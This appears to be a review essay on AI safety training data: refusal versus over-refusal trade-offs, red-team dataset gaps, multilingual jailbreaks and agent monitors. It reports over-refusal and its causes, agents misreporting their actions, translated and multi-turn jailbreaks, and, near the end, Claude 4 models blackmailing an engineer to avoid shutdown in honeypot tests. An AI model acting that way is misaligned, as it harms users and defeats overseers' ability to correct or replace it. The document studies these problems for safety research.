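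Suppose, as a simplification, that each harmful training example raises the tendency to refuse by 1 unit for other harmful prompts and by 0.8 for harmless look-alikes. Each look-alike with a helpful answer lowers the tendency by 1 for look-alikes and by 0.8 for harmful prompts. After 100 harmful examples, the tendency to refuse has risen by 100 for harmful prompts and by 80 for look-alikes.

| Look-alikes added to 100 harmful examples | Tendency to refuse harmful prompts | Tendency to refuse look-alikes |
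|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +80 |
| 50 | +60 | +30 |
| 100 | +20 | −20 |
| 200 | −60 | −120 |

The model becomes both more likely to refuse harmful prompts and less likely to refuse harmless ones only if there are between 80 and 125 look-alikes. If the similarity were 0.5, any number between 50 and 200 would work. The harder it is for a model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, the more precisely the developer has to balance them. In real training the balance can be less precise, because a model makes smaller updates on examples it has already learned, and it can learn to separate the two kinds.

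Before safety training, Lu and colleagues propose pushing the model's internal activity on harmful prompts away from its activity on harmless look-alikes. They report that this reduces over-refusal while preserving the safety gains. But the look-alikes they used were the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which is also one of their tests, so the result on that test probably overstates the method's benefit.

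### Training on a model's own failures

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on mixing. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. The model answered each jailbreak 64 times, and three classifiers decided by majority vote which answers were harmful. A prompt's hardness was the share of its answers that were harmful.

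More than half of the prompts never drew a harmful answer, and five always did. The remaining 2,388 drew at least one harmful and one safe answer. The researchers paired each of these prompts with a randomly chosen safe answer the model had already given. They kept the same pairs in every training set, so differences between the sets come from the prompts.

One model trained on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. Two more trained on the same halves, with the harmful prompts alternating with an equal number of harmless look-alikes. The look-alikes were requests in the style of jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing, and the answers were again the model's own. A control model trained only on plain harmless prompts.

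| Training data (8B model) | Attack success | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
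| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

The model trained only on the hardest jailbreaks had the lowest attack success rate in the table, with almost no successful attacks on the WildJailbreak test. But it also refused five out of six harmless requests in the same style and about a third of plain harmless prompts.

Adding look-alikes to the hardest half lowered false refusals by 35 percentage points on the WildJailbreak test and raised attack success by 3 points. The harmful half of the data was identical and in the same order, so the added examples caused the change. Even so, the mixed model refused more than twice as many look-alikes as the original model.

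The safety gain was also smaller on another set of jailbreaks, from WildGuardMix. The original model's attack success rate there was 3.2%. Mixed training with the hardest half lowered it to 2.9%, while using the random half raised it to 4.4%.

Gupta and colleagues chose harmful prompts that the model sometimes got wrong, but kept any harmless look-alike that it answered at least once in four tries, including those it answered every time. The original model already answered these prompts helpfully more than 80% of the time, so many of them taught it little. They dropped the look-alikes that the model refused every time, about 9% of the total, because there was no helpful answer to train on. Harder look-alikes, with answers from another model, might have lowered false refusals further.

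A 3-billion-parameter model had a steeper trade-off. Training on the hardest half cut attack success from 20.1% to 1.1% but raised false refusals on the WildJailbreak look-alikes from 14.3% to 90.0%. With look-alikes in the mixture, attack success was 3.4% and false refusals were 66.2%. Some of this model's safety gain may not come from safety data, because training on plain harmless prompts alone lowered attack success to 11.8%.

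### The hardest half or a random half

In the mixed sets, choosing the hardest prompts lowered attack success from 7.9% to 5.1% on the larger model and from 6.8% to 3.4% on the smaller one. It also raised false refusals on the WildJailbreak look-alikes, from 30.0% to 49.0% and from 52.4% to 66.2%, respectively. Without look-alikes, choosing the hardest prompts made little difference to attack success, which was already close to zero.

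Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on the hardest prompts tends to make a model refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, while training on a broader range teaches it to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They call this a possible explanation, and no run in the experiment tests it.

A simpler explanation is that the hardest half trains the model in the same way, only more strongly. Most of the easier prompts had drawn a harmful answer at most three times in 64, so the model had little to learn from them. On this view, a developer could get a similar result by training for less time on hard prompts. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The hardest prompts also came first, so the order may have contributed, and each set had only one run.

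*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same safety advantage for hard prompts in a cleaner comparison. (This is a different group from the one that tested STAR-1.) The researchers divided harmful prompts into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. On all three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely led to lower attack success than training on those already refused. They did not report over-refusal for this comparison, though Gupta and colleagues found that hard prompts increased it.

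### When more safety data lowers safety

*DataRx* is mainly about fine-tuning an already safe model for a particular task, such as solving mathematics problems or translating. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples in all. They took these from either BeaverTails or Aegis, another public safety dataset. The table gives average attack success over seven tasks.

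| Safety data added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding a random 1% from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate, while adding 1% from Aegis cut it by more than half. The quality of the answers probably explains the difference. BeaverTails contains many unsafe answers, and this kind of training teaches the model to copy them. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks how to slip an insect into somebody's food, and the supposed safety answer starts to give help.

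Their selection method looks for examples that supply something the model lacks. It compares the model's internal activity on its own answer with its activity on the dataset's answer, and prefers examples in which the dataset's answer is much more like a refusal. It also considers only refusals of harmful requests, and this filter may account for much of the gain on BeaverTails. A rival method that applied a similar filter and then sampled evenly across harm categories lowered Llama's rate from 59.2% to 27.9%. The selection method brought it down to 13.7%. (Another table in the paper gives 17.2% for the same setting, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.)

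Zhang and colleagues then varied the amount of safety data while training models on grade-school mathematics problems. As they added more BeaverTails data, the models became less safe. A small amount of Aegis data improved safety markedly, but adding more sometimes reduced it again. Safer models generally refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

The researchers explain these results by saying that poor answers in BeaverTails interfere with what the model already knows, and that a narrow selection from Aegis may lead it to overfit to a few kinds of risk. The explanation for BeaverTails has good support, since better selection from the same dataset reversed most of the damage. The one for Aegis is a guess, because the researchers varied only the amount of data and didn't compare narrow and broad selections at each amount. A model's score can also vary between runs by chance.

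The effect of the 1% of safety data also depended heavily on the other 99%. When the safety data was random examples from Aegis, the success rate of attacks on Mistral fell from 77% to 16% if the task was choosing the right word to complete a sentence's meaning, but only from 82% to 81% if the task was writing code. A ratio that works with one kind of general data may therefore have almost no effect with another.

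### Two searches for the best mixture

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* explains why its dataset, LIS, has 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 look-alikes. The researchers first trained a Llama model on safety examples alone. Increasing the number of examples from 600 to 1,200 lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 2.75% to 0.85%, and adding another 600 lowered it only to 0.70%. They then trained on 15 combinations of the two kinds of data.

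| Safety examples | Look-alikes | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,200 | 1,400 | 1.20% | 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.05% | 1.6% |

The first 600 look-alikes made a large difference, but the differences among the last few rows are too small to show which combination is best. The over-refusal test had 500 prompts, so 1.4% is seven refusals and 1.8% is nine. The unsafe-answer test had 2,000 prompts, so 1.10% is 22 unsafe answers and 1.05% is 21.

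The test prompts, which came from the same sources as the training data, also understated over-refusal. On these prompts, training with safety examples alone seemed to cause only 12% over-refusal, compared with an average of 56.5% on five outside benchmarks. The final training used 2,400 examples and a higher learning rate, which probably explains part of the gap. The outside benchmarks also show what each half of LIS contributes when the total stays at 2,400 examples.

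| Training data | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the safety examples with harmless look-alikes halved over-refusal and raised the rate of harmful answers by about two percentage points. This is stronger evidence for including look-alikes than the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, because replacing examples kept the dataset the same size, while their mixed sets were twice as large as their harmful-only ones.

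The content of the look-alikes affected refusals even when the ratio stayed the same. The language model Gemini 3.0 Flash created the look-alikes by rewriting harmless prompts to seem more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged them. It then checked that they were still harmless and wrote answers that help with the harmless part of each request and warn about any risk. When the researchers used a different list of safety features to choose the starting prompts and the safety examples, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 27.7% to 39.1%, with almost no change in harmful answers. Quality control is also harder for look-alikes than for harmful prompts. A specialist judged 9% of a sample of 200 look-alikes unsuitable because they were either harmful or posed no risk. Training on a harmful prompt with a helpful answer would teach the model to help with harmful requests.

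*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes six training runs of a Brazilian-Portuguese model. Each run included 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, and only the amount of general data changed, from 10% to 60% of the mixture. The researchers tested each model on 16 harmful prompts and 34 harmless ones.

With 10% general data, the model wrongly refused 11 of the 34 harmless prompts. The number fell to three at 40% and two at 50%, then rose to four at 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful prompts with up to 30% general data, 15 at 40%, 14 at 50% and 15 at 60%. The researchers recommend 40%, but acknowledge that the test was small and that they ran it only once for each percentage.

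The sharp drop in false refusals between 10% and 40% general data is fairly convincing, but the exact optimum is uncertain because the rise at 60% amounts to two prompts. Even refusing all 16 harmful prompts is consistent with a true refusal rate as low as about 81%, using a 95% confidence interval. Because the number of other examples stayed fixed, raising the general share from 10% to 60% also increased the total from about 2,000 examples to 4,500, so longer training may have contributed to the results.

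Results from earlier versions of the model suggest that helpful answers to borderline prompts also matter. Increasing these answers from 145 to 280, including more about people in crisis, reduced false refusals from eight to four out of 34, while general data stayed at about 48%. On a later, larger test, the final version refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

### How the form of the answer moves the boundary

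A developer can also reduce false refusals without changing the mixture. Kim and Kim used no look-alikes and varied only the form of the safety answers. Their variations included moving the stock refusal, rewording it, and replacing it with a polite phrase. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B complied with.

| Form of the safety answers | Harmless prompts, XSTest | Harmful prompts, MaliciousInstruct |
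|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons, with the refusal at the end | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

The polite phrase contains no refusal, yet it caused almost as many false refusals as the stock apology. When a fixed opening appears only in safety answers, the model seems to learn a habit of using it that alarming words can trigger. Once the model has written the opening, it tends to go on to explain why the request is wrong. Varying the refusal's wording weakened the habit, and moving the refusal to the end of the answer weakened it slightly more.

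Kim and Kim tested this account by attaching the stock refusal only to training answers about one keyword, such as "shoot", and giving only reasons in the rest. Compliance with harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance for "drug" and "kill" barely changed. The results for "money" are less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal was attached to that word but also fell to 42% when it was attached to any of the others.

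They also measured which words in a prompt most affected each model's uncertainty about how to begin its answer. For the model trained on reasons alone, the influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts. For the model trained with stock refusals, this was true of only 7 prompts, and in 48 the influential word merely sounded risky.

On Mistral-7B, giving reasons that name the requested act raised compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 49% to 83%, but compliance with MaliciousInstruct prompts also rose, from 0% to 8%. Early results from Bianchi and colleagues suggest that this is still a much better tradeoff than simply using fewer safety examples.

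### Coverage on the harmless side

The best action on a benign look-alike, a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, is to answer. If every alarming prompt in the safety data is paired with a refusal, the data contain no examples of answering a look-alike, and the concentrability coefficient for the best policy is infinite. Adding harmful topics, languages or jailbreak styles does not help, because it adds only refusals. Like the pessimistic learner that refuses whatever it has no evidence about, the model has no evidence in its safety data that answering is right.

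The training data therefore has to include harmless requests that share the topics and styles of the harmful ones. If a developer adds jailbreaks written as film scripts, the data should also contain harmless film scripts. The Portuguese runs suggest that general data helps, but an ordinary instruction to summarize an article differs too much from a harmful request to show the model which similar requests it should answer. Wang and colleagues used the same remedy for STAR-1, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

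### Why no single ratio is best

Several of these studies ended up with roughly equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, but that is weak evidence for a general rule. Gupta and colleagues tried only two mixtures, one with equal numbers and one with no look-alikes. The search behind LIS covered a wider range, but its best few combinations performed too similarly to rank.

Even perfect measurements would not settle the ratio, because the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a harmful answer does $c_h$ in damage and a false refusal $c_b$, and users send $n_h$ jailbreaks and $n_b$ look-alikes. The total cost is

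$$n_h c_h \times \text{attack success} + n_b c_b \times \text{false refusals}.$$

Only the relative weight $w=n_hc_h/(n_bc_b)$ affects which model is best. The best choice for the 8B model changes three times as $w$ rises, based on Gupta and colleagues' results on the two WildJailbreak tests.

| Weight $w$ | Cheapest option for the 8B model |
|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | No further training |
| 2.1 to 6.8 | Random half and look-alikes |
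| 6.8 to 11.6 | Hardest half and look-alikes |
| Above 11.6 | Hardest half alone |

If look-alikes are 100 times as common as jailbreaks and a harmful answer is 500 times as bad as a false refusal, $w$ is 5 and the random half with look-alikes is best. If look-alikes are instead 1,000 times as common, $w$ is 0.5 and the developer would do better to leave the model unchanged. If a harmful answer could help somebody make a weapon, the harm might be so great that the developer would accept refusing most look-alikes. The best data also differs between two models from the same family, since at $w = 5$ the best option for the 3B model would be training on plain harmless prompts alone.

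The right ratio also depends on how the answers are written. A set that opens every refusal with the same apology probably needs more look-alikes than one that gives reasons, because it causes more false refusals to correct. The best a developer can do is try several mixtures on its own model and weigh the errors by how much each kind matters for its own use. The look-alikes in that test should come from a different source than those in the training data, since over-refusal looked several times rarer on the LIS validation set than on outside benchmarks.

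## What red-team datasets leave out

A developer can only balance or filter harmful prompts that somebody has already collected. Many of these prompts come from red-team data, and the people who make such data narrow it at every step. They recruit certain attackers, pay them for certain results, work from a list of harms, and filter the prompts they collect. Changing the training mixture cannot restore a kind of request lost in this process.

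### Who finds the attacks

Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset is early and unusually well documented. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. In each attack, a worker tried to "make the AI behave badly" in a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used many of these choices to train a preference model that scores how harmless an answer is. Anything the workers didn't think to try is therefore missing from both the dataset and the judgments used to train the preference model.

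In the red-team dataset from Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Of the 115 who filled in a demographic survey, 94 were white, 74 had a college degree, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether workers' backgrounds affected their attacks.

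Pay also shaped the data. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X beginning with the letter Y. Changing X and Y produces many prompts but adds very little coverage.

Reviewers later tagged 1,000 of the attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics, while self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. The tag "Other" was also common, which suggests that the 20 topics missed much of what the workers tried. The reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

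Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks in their red-team dataset that asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic staff had discovered that one model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, but the dataset had no attacks of that kind either. The workers' instructions were open-ended to encourage creativity. So a large, loosely directed group can miss attacks that a few people with more knowledge of the models find informally.

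### Reused prompts and inherited harm lists

Later developers often start from datasets like this one. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. About half were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural conversations between users and models. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. This reuse continues in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which describes a testing framework that runs on sixteen red-team datasets with about 7,000 harmful prompts in total.

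Röttger and colleagues think the trend toward reusing prompts may be a sign of a maturing field. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also makes the supply of prompts look larger than it is. For example, most of the prompts in the pool behind STAR-1 repeated one another. Reuse can also discard part of the original data, as when BeaverTails kept only the opening questions of red-team conversations.

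For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work on red-team datasets, 12 of whom had created their own data and 10 of whom had reused existing data. Among those who reused data, diversity was often "inherited rather than intentionally constructed". One participant considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks. Few participants asked whether the taxonomy was complete.

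Personal judgment narrowed the data as well. One participant mostly chose prompts about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another gathered a list of social stigmas and kept those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only on single-turn prompts. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, and the interviewers found that the question "risk for whom" usually went unaddressed.

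Many participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about how the largest laboratories build their private datasets. But the interviewers invited people partly based on downloads and citations, so many other researchers probably use these participants' data.

Filtering a dataset also limits it to the filters' definitions of harm. One participant selected prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, then kept only those whose answers another classifier, Llama Guard, labeled harmful. This would have excluded any new kind of harm that either tool failed to detect.

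The effects of prompt writing and filtering multiply. Suppose one kind of request makes up 5% of harmful use but only 1% of the prompts attackers write, because they rarely think of it. If a filter then keeps 30% of these prompts and 90% of the others, their share falls to about 0.3%, and the prompt factor in the concentrability coefficient rises from 5 to about 15. A random sample of 1,000 of the remaining examples would contain about three of these requests, no matter how good the answers are.

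### The threat-model coverage gap

A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test considers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model is designed for and the population that uses the system. The usual benchmarks are in English and reflect American and British law and Western institutions. A good result on such a test can be valid but provide no evidence about the model's safety for people outside the intended population.

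Gaikwad compares this with older failures in other fields. Cryptographers spent years studying the mathematics of secure systems, but a 1993 survey found that nearly all cash machine fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedure. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. In a 2020 study, the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. In both cases, testing harder in the same way would not have exposed the problem.

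Gaikwad's proposed remedy is to evaluate red-teaming on two axes. Search efficiency is how well a method finds failures within a stated threat model, and threat-model expansion is how fast it finds kinds of harm that nobody had cataloged. Gaikwad also wants every benchmark to come with a list of the languages, jurisdictions and settings it leaves out. But the paper doesn't define a unit for expansion, so a red team could inflate its count by splitting one harm into several.

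Gaikwad translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests, but it answered 35 of the 375 translations (9.3%) unsafely. It gave unsafe answers to 24 of the 125 translations with background text attached, compared with 11 of the 250 translations of plain requests.

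The result supports only part of the argument. Every translated request is for something already on HarmBench's list, so the experiment measures a gap in language coverage and can't reveal a missing category of harm. The statistical test also treats the five translations of each request as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. A small classifier judged the answers, and no native speakers checked them.

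Developers could also close gaps after release by adding reported failures to their training data. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and points out that translated prompts jailbroke GPT-4 in 79% of attempts in a 2023 study. The studies used different models and methods, so the fall from 79% to 9% is only suggestive. But incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harm from a conversation in Yoruba, and faster retraining doesn't fix unreported failures.

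### Gaps by language

In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 113 of the 144 datasets were entirely in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2025 review of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, only a few papers have dealt with multilingual training data.

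Even a dataset that covers many languages may contain very little material in some of them. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 21 resources one language at a time, for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. Three of the five native Hausa resources deal with hate or offensive speech. Another has sentiment labels for tweets but no harm labels, and the last has only 14 test prompts, all about violence against individuals.

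The audit found ten Swahili resources and eight French ones, but these counts were misleading because several of the Swahili resources reused the same tweets. One has 101,014 labeled items, all from three collections already in the audit, and counting them again would have made the Swahili material look about four times as large. Nearly all the native material in both African languages came from Twitter. Hateful tweets can help train a classifier, but they aren't requests to a chatbot and don't come with answers for a model to learn from.

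Translating a dataset adds languages but no new kinds of harm. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes 1.91 million examples in 17 languages for training safety classifiers, of which 1.47 million are machine translations from a single dataset. The 17 languages do not include Hausa or Swahili. Translation quality also varies by language. Onuoha and colleagues report that another project used the same process to produce Swahili and Hausa versions of safety policies. The Swahili versions scored 93 for translation quality and the Hausa versions 66, which was below the project's minimum.

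Onuoha and colleagues link these gaps to how models fail. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili drew unsafe answers. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated the test on newer models in 2026, single-turn attacks mostly failed, but multi-turn attacks drew harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time. The African-language datasets mostly lack multi-turn conversations.

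This fits the idea that developers fixed what existing data let them measure, but doesn't prove it, because the audit covers public resources and laboratories also train on private data. Long conversations weaken refusals in English too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study that found certain models 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English.

However, a model is not always unsafe in a language missing from its safety data. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested the company's Phi-3.5 models in four languages. The later stages of training had used only English, but refusals carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three have plenty of training text, though, and the team cautions that the result may not hold for languages with less.

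### Gaps in data for agents

Agents can cause harm without writing anything that looks harmful, for example by sending a file to the wrong person. Lists of harmful requests don't cover such cases well. The safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models also lacked tool-use data. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to fill such gaps in the training data for a monitor, a model that checks each action an agent proposes and then lets the agent continue, asks a question or stops it.

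The researchers began with recorded agent runs and classified every violation by the rule the agent broke, the mistake it made, the resulting harm, and the source of the pressure to act unsafely. That source might be the user, a web page, another agent, or the agent's stored memory. The classification showed which categories had few examples. GPT-5.6 then invented tasks for the rare categories, wrote full runs, and reviewed the results.

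The process added 512 unsafe runs, of which 328 targeted errors the monitor was making and 184 targeted rare categories. Each unsafe run has a harmless twin that is identical up to the critical action, where a single detail differs, such as a permission or a recipient. Like benign look-alikes in refusal data, these twins prevent a monitor from telling the two runs apart by topic or style.

Several rare categories grew as a share of the unsafe runs. Cases in which an agent misreported its actions grew 7.9-fold, and violations driven by stored memory grew 2.7-fold. Gu and colleagues report that adding the new data reduced missed violations without blocking more harmless work. Their comparison doesn't include an equal number of extra runs from common categories, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

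Two categories stayed almost empty, even though the process was supposed to target rare ones: environmental harm, and violations caused by a faulty or contradictory policy given to the agent. The paper doesn't explain why. The environmental gap may exist because the invented tasks came from twelve fields, such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, none of which was mainly about the environment. We only know about these two gaps because Gu and colleagues had listed both categories. A harm they hadn't listed would have been just as absent from the data, and no chart of the categories would have shown it.

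### Can automated red-teaming fill the gaps?

StepSafe shows why automation is appealing. A team with a model and a list of rare categories can produce hundreds of examples without recruiting anyone. Gaikwad acknowledges that on several benchmarks, automated attackers find more failures than people do, faster and at lower cost. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their automated tool let them cover far more risks than manual testing would have.

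Automation can also vary the imagined user. *AutoRed* (2025) describes prompts from simulated users who differ in industry, skill level and attitude, and TRIDENT used invented characters in a similar way. This might reduce the bias that comes from a few crowdworkers writing many of the prompts, provided that the model's portrayals of nurses or farmers, for example, are reasonably accurate.

Gaikwad objects that an automated attacker searches only the list it is given, and that searching harder won't reveal that the list is incomplete. The objection is strongest when one model does every job. In StepSafe, GPT-5.6 both wrote and reviewed the tasks, so it could have left out a harm it didn't recognize and then missed the omission in review.

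Automation can still help with expansion, despite this objection. Some of Gaikwad's own evidence comes from an automated method, which found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single-turn English ones. A person had to choose to vary the language and the number of turns, but the search itself was automated. A developer could also ask a model to propose missing categories or to sort real conversations without a fixed list. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if an automated attacker limited to an English-centered list found local harms as often as evaluators from the places concerned. That would be a fair test, but the paper doesn't include it.

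Human red teams can also miss failures that aren't on an existing list. The 2022 crowdworkers missed code and role-play, and most of the practitioners in the interviews were computer scientists working from similar sources. To go beyond the list, a red team needs to know something about the setting that the list's writers didn't. It makes sense to pay people with that knowledge to find new kinds of failure, and then to use automation to produce many varied examples of each.

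Red-team datasets need continual updating because models keep gaining new abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft warn that safety benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm", so they can't be relied on when a model gains a new ability. As models grew more persuasive, the team tested whether one could run a scam by voice. They jailbroke a language model, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech tools. A dataset of harmful questions would not have contained this scenario, because the danger came from combining the model with other software.

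### Coverage of a list and coverage of use

Developers often describe a dataset by the number of harm categories it includes. But safety in use depends on the share of actual requests that resemble something in the data, which can be very different from the share of listed categories that have examples.

Suppose a dataset has examples in all 14 of its categories, but every example is a direct, single-turn request in English. If 60% of harmful requests in use are in English, half of those come in a single turn, and 70% of the single-turn ones are direct, then the data match only

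$$0.6\times0.5\times0.7=21\%$$

of harmful requests, even if the 14 categories include every possible harm. A model may still refuse many of the other 79%, because refusals partly carry over, but the category count gives no indication of how many.

A dataset's measured category coverage can rise while its data stay the same. A dataset with examples in 12 of 14 categories covers 86% of them. If the developer merges the two empty categories into related ones that have examples, coverage rises to 100%.

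A list of malicious requests also leaves out people who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how a chatbot responded to users who were grieving or thinking about self-harm. They argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

A better measure would start from a random sample of real requests. Statisticians have a simple estimate of what such a sample misses. If $n$ requests include $f_1$ kinds that appear exactly once, the share of all requests that belong to kinds absent from the sample is about

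$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 60 kinds of request each appear only once in a random sample of 2,000 requests, an estimated 3% or so of use is of kinds the developer hasn't seen. This share, called the missing mass, limits even perfect expert data. The calculation doesn't work on red-team data, because 50 prolific crowdworkers are not a random sample of users. It also depends on how finely requests are divided into kinds, and it doesn't account for attackers who change their methods after the sample is taken. Companies that run chatbots have the conversations needed for this estimate, but most outside researchers don't.

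## What laboratories report from their own safety training

Developers can retrain a commercial model from an early stage and change only its safety data, which outsiders can't do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such experiments. It covers Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down.

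In this test, the model works as an agent with access to a company's email. It learns from the messages that an engineer is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Tests like this are called honeypots, because they contain a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Two others give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or training for other abilities might have had a harmful side effect. They think the third explanation, a gap in the safety data, is largely responsible. Nearly all of that data was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. This had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

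On this account, when its safety data don't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text. The honeypot reads like the opening of a thriller, and science fiction has many AIs that resist being shut down. Two results fit this account. On the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. Misbehavior on the honeypots also fell when the researchers first trained a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories were not about blackmail, and the later fine-tuning was unchanged.

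The diagnosis is plausible but unproven, because stories about good AIs might offset a bad habit whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that behavior kept improving during later reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the first two explanations. But those runs used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training on coding or other skills contributed to the problem.

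If the diagnosis is right, the model did the opposite of what a pessimistic learner would do. With no examples of agents facing replacement, such a learner would have had no basis for trying blackmail. Ordinary fine-tuning may instead leave behavior in unfamiliar situations much as it was after pretraining, in which case the danger of a gap in the safety data depends partly on what the model learned during pretraining.

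### Better answers to similar prompts

Anthropic's researchers first tried training on scenarios like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of answers. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behavior across the three honeypots.

| Safety data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
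|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered for good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set had about 10,000 transcripts. A judge model had confirmed that the assistant resisted temptation in every one, yet training on them removed less than a third of the misbehavior. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's regular training worked even less well.

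The researchers produced the better-reasoned answers by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They removed the added instruction before training. The most effective version of it described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty, speaks up against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to people.

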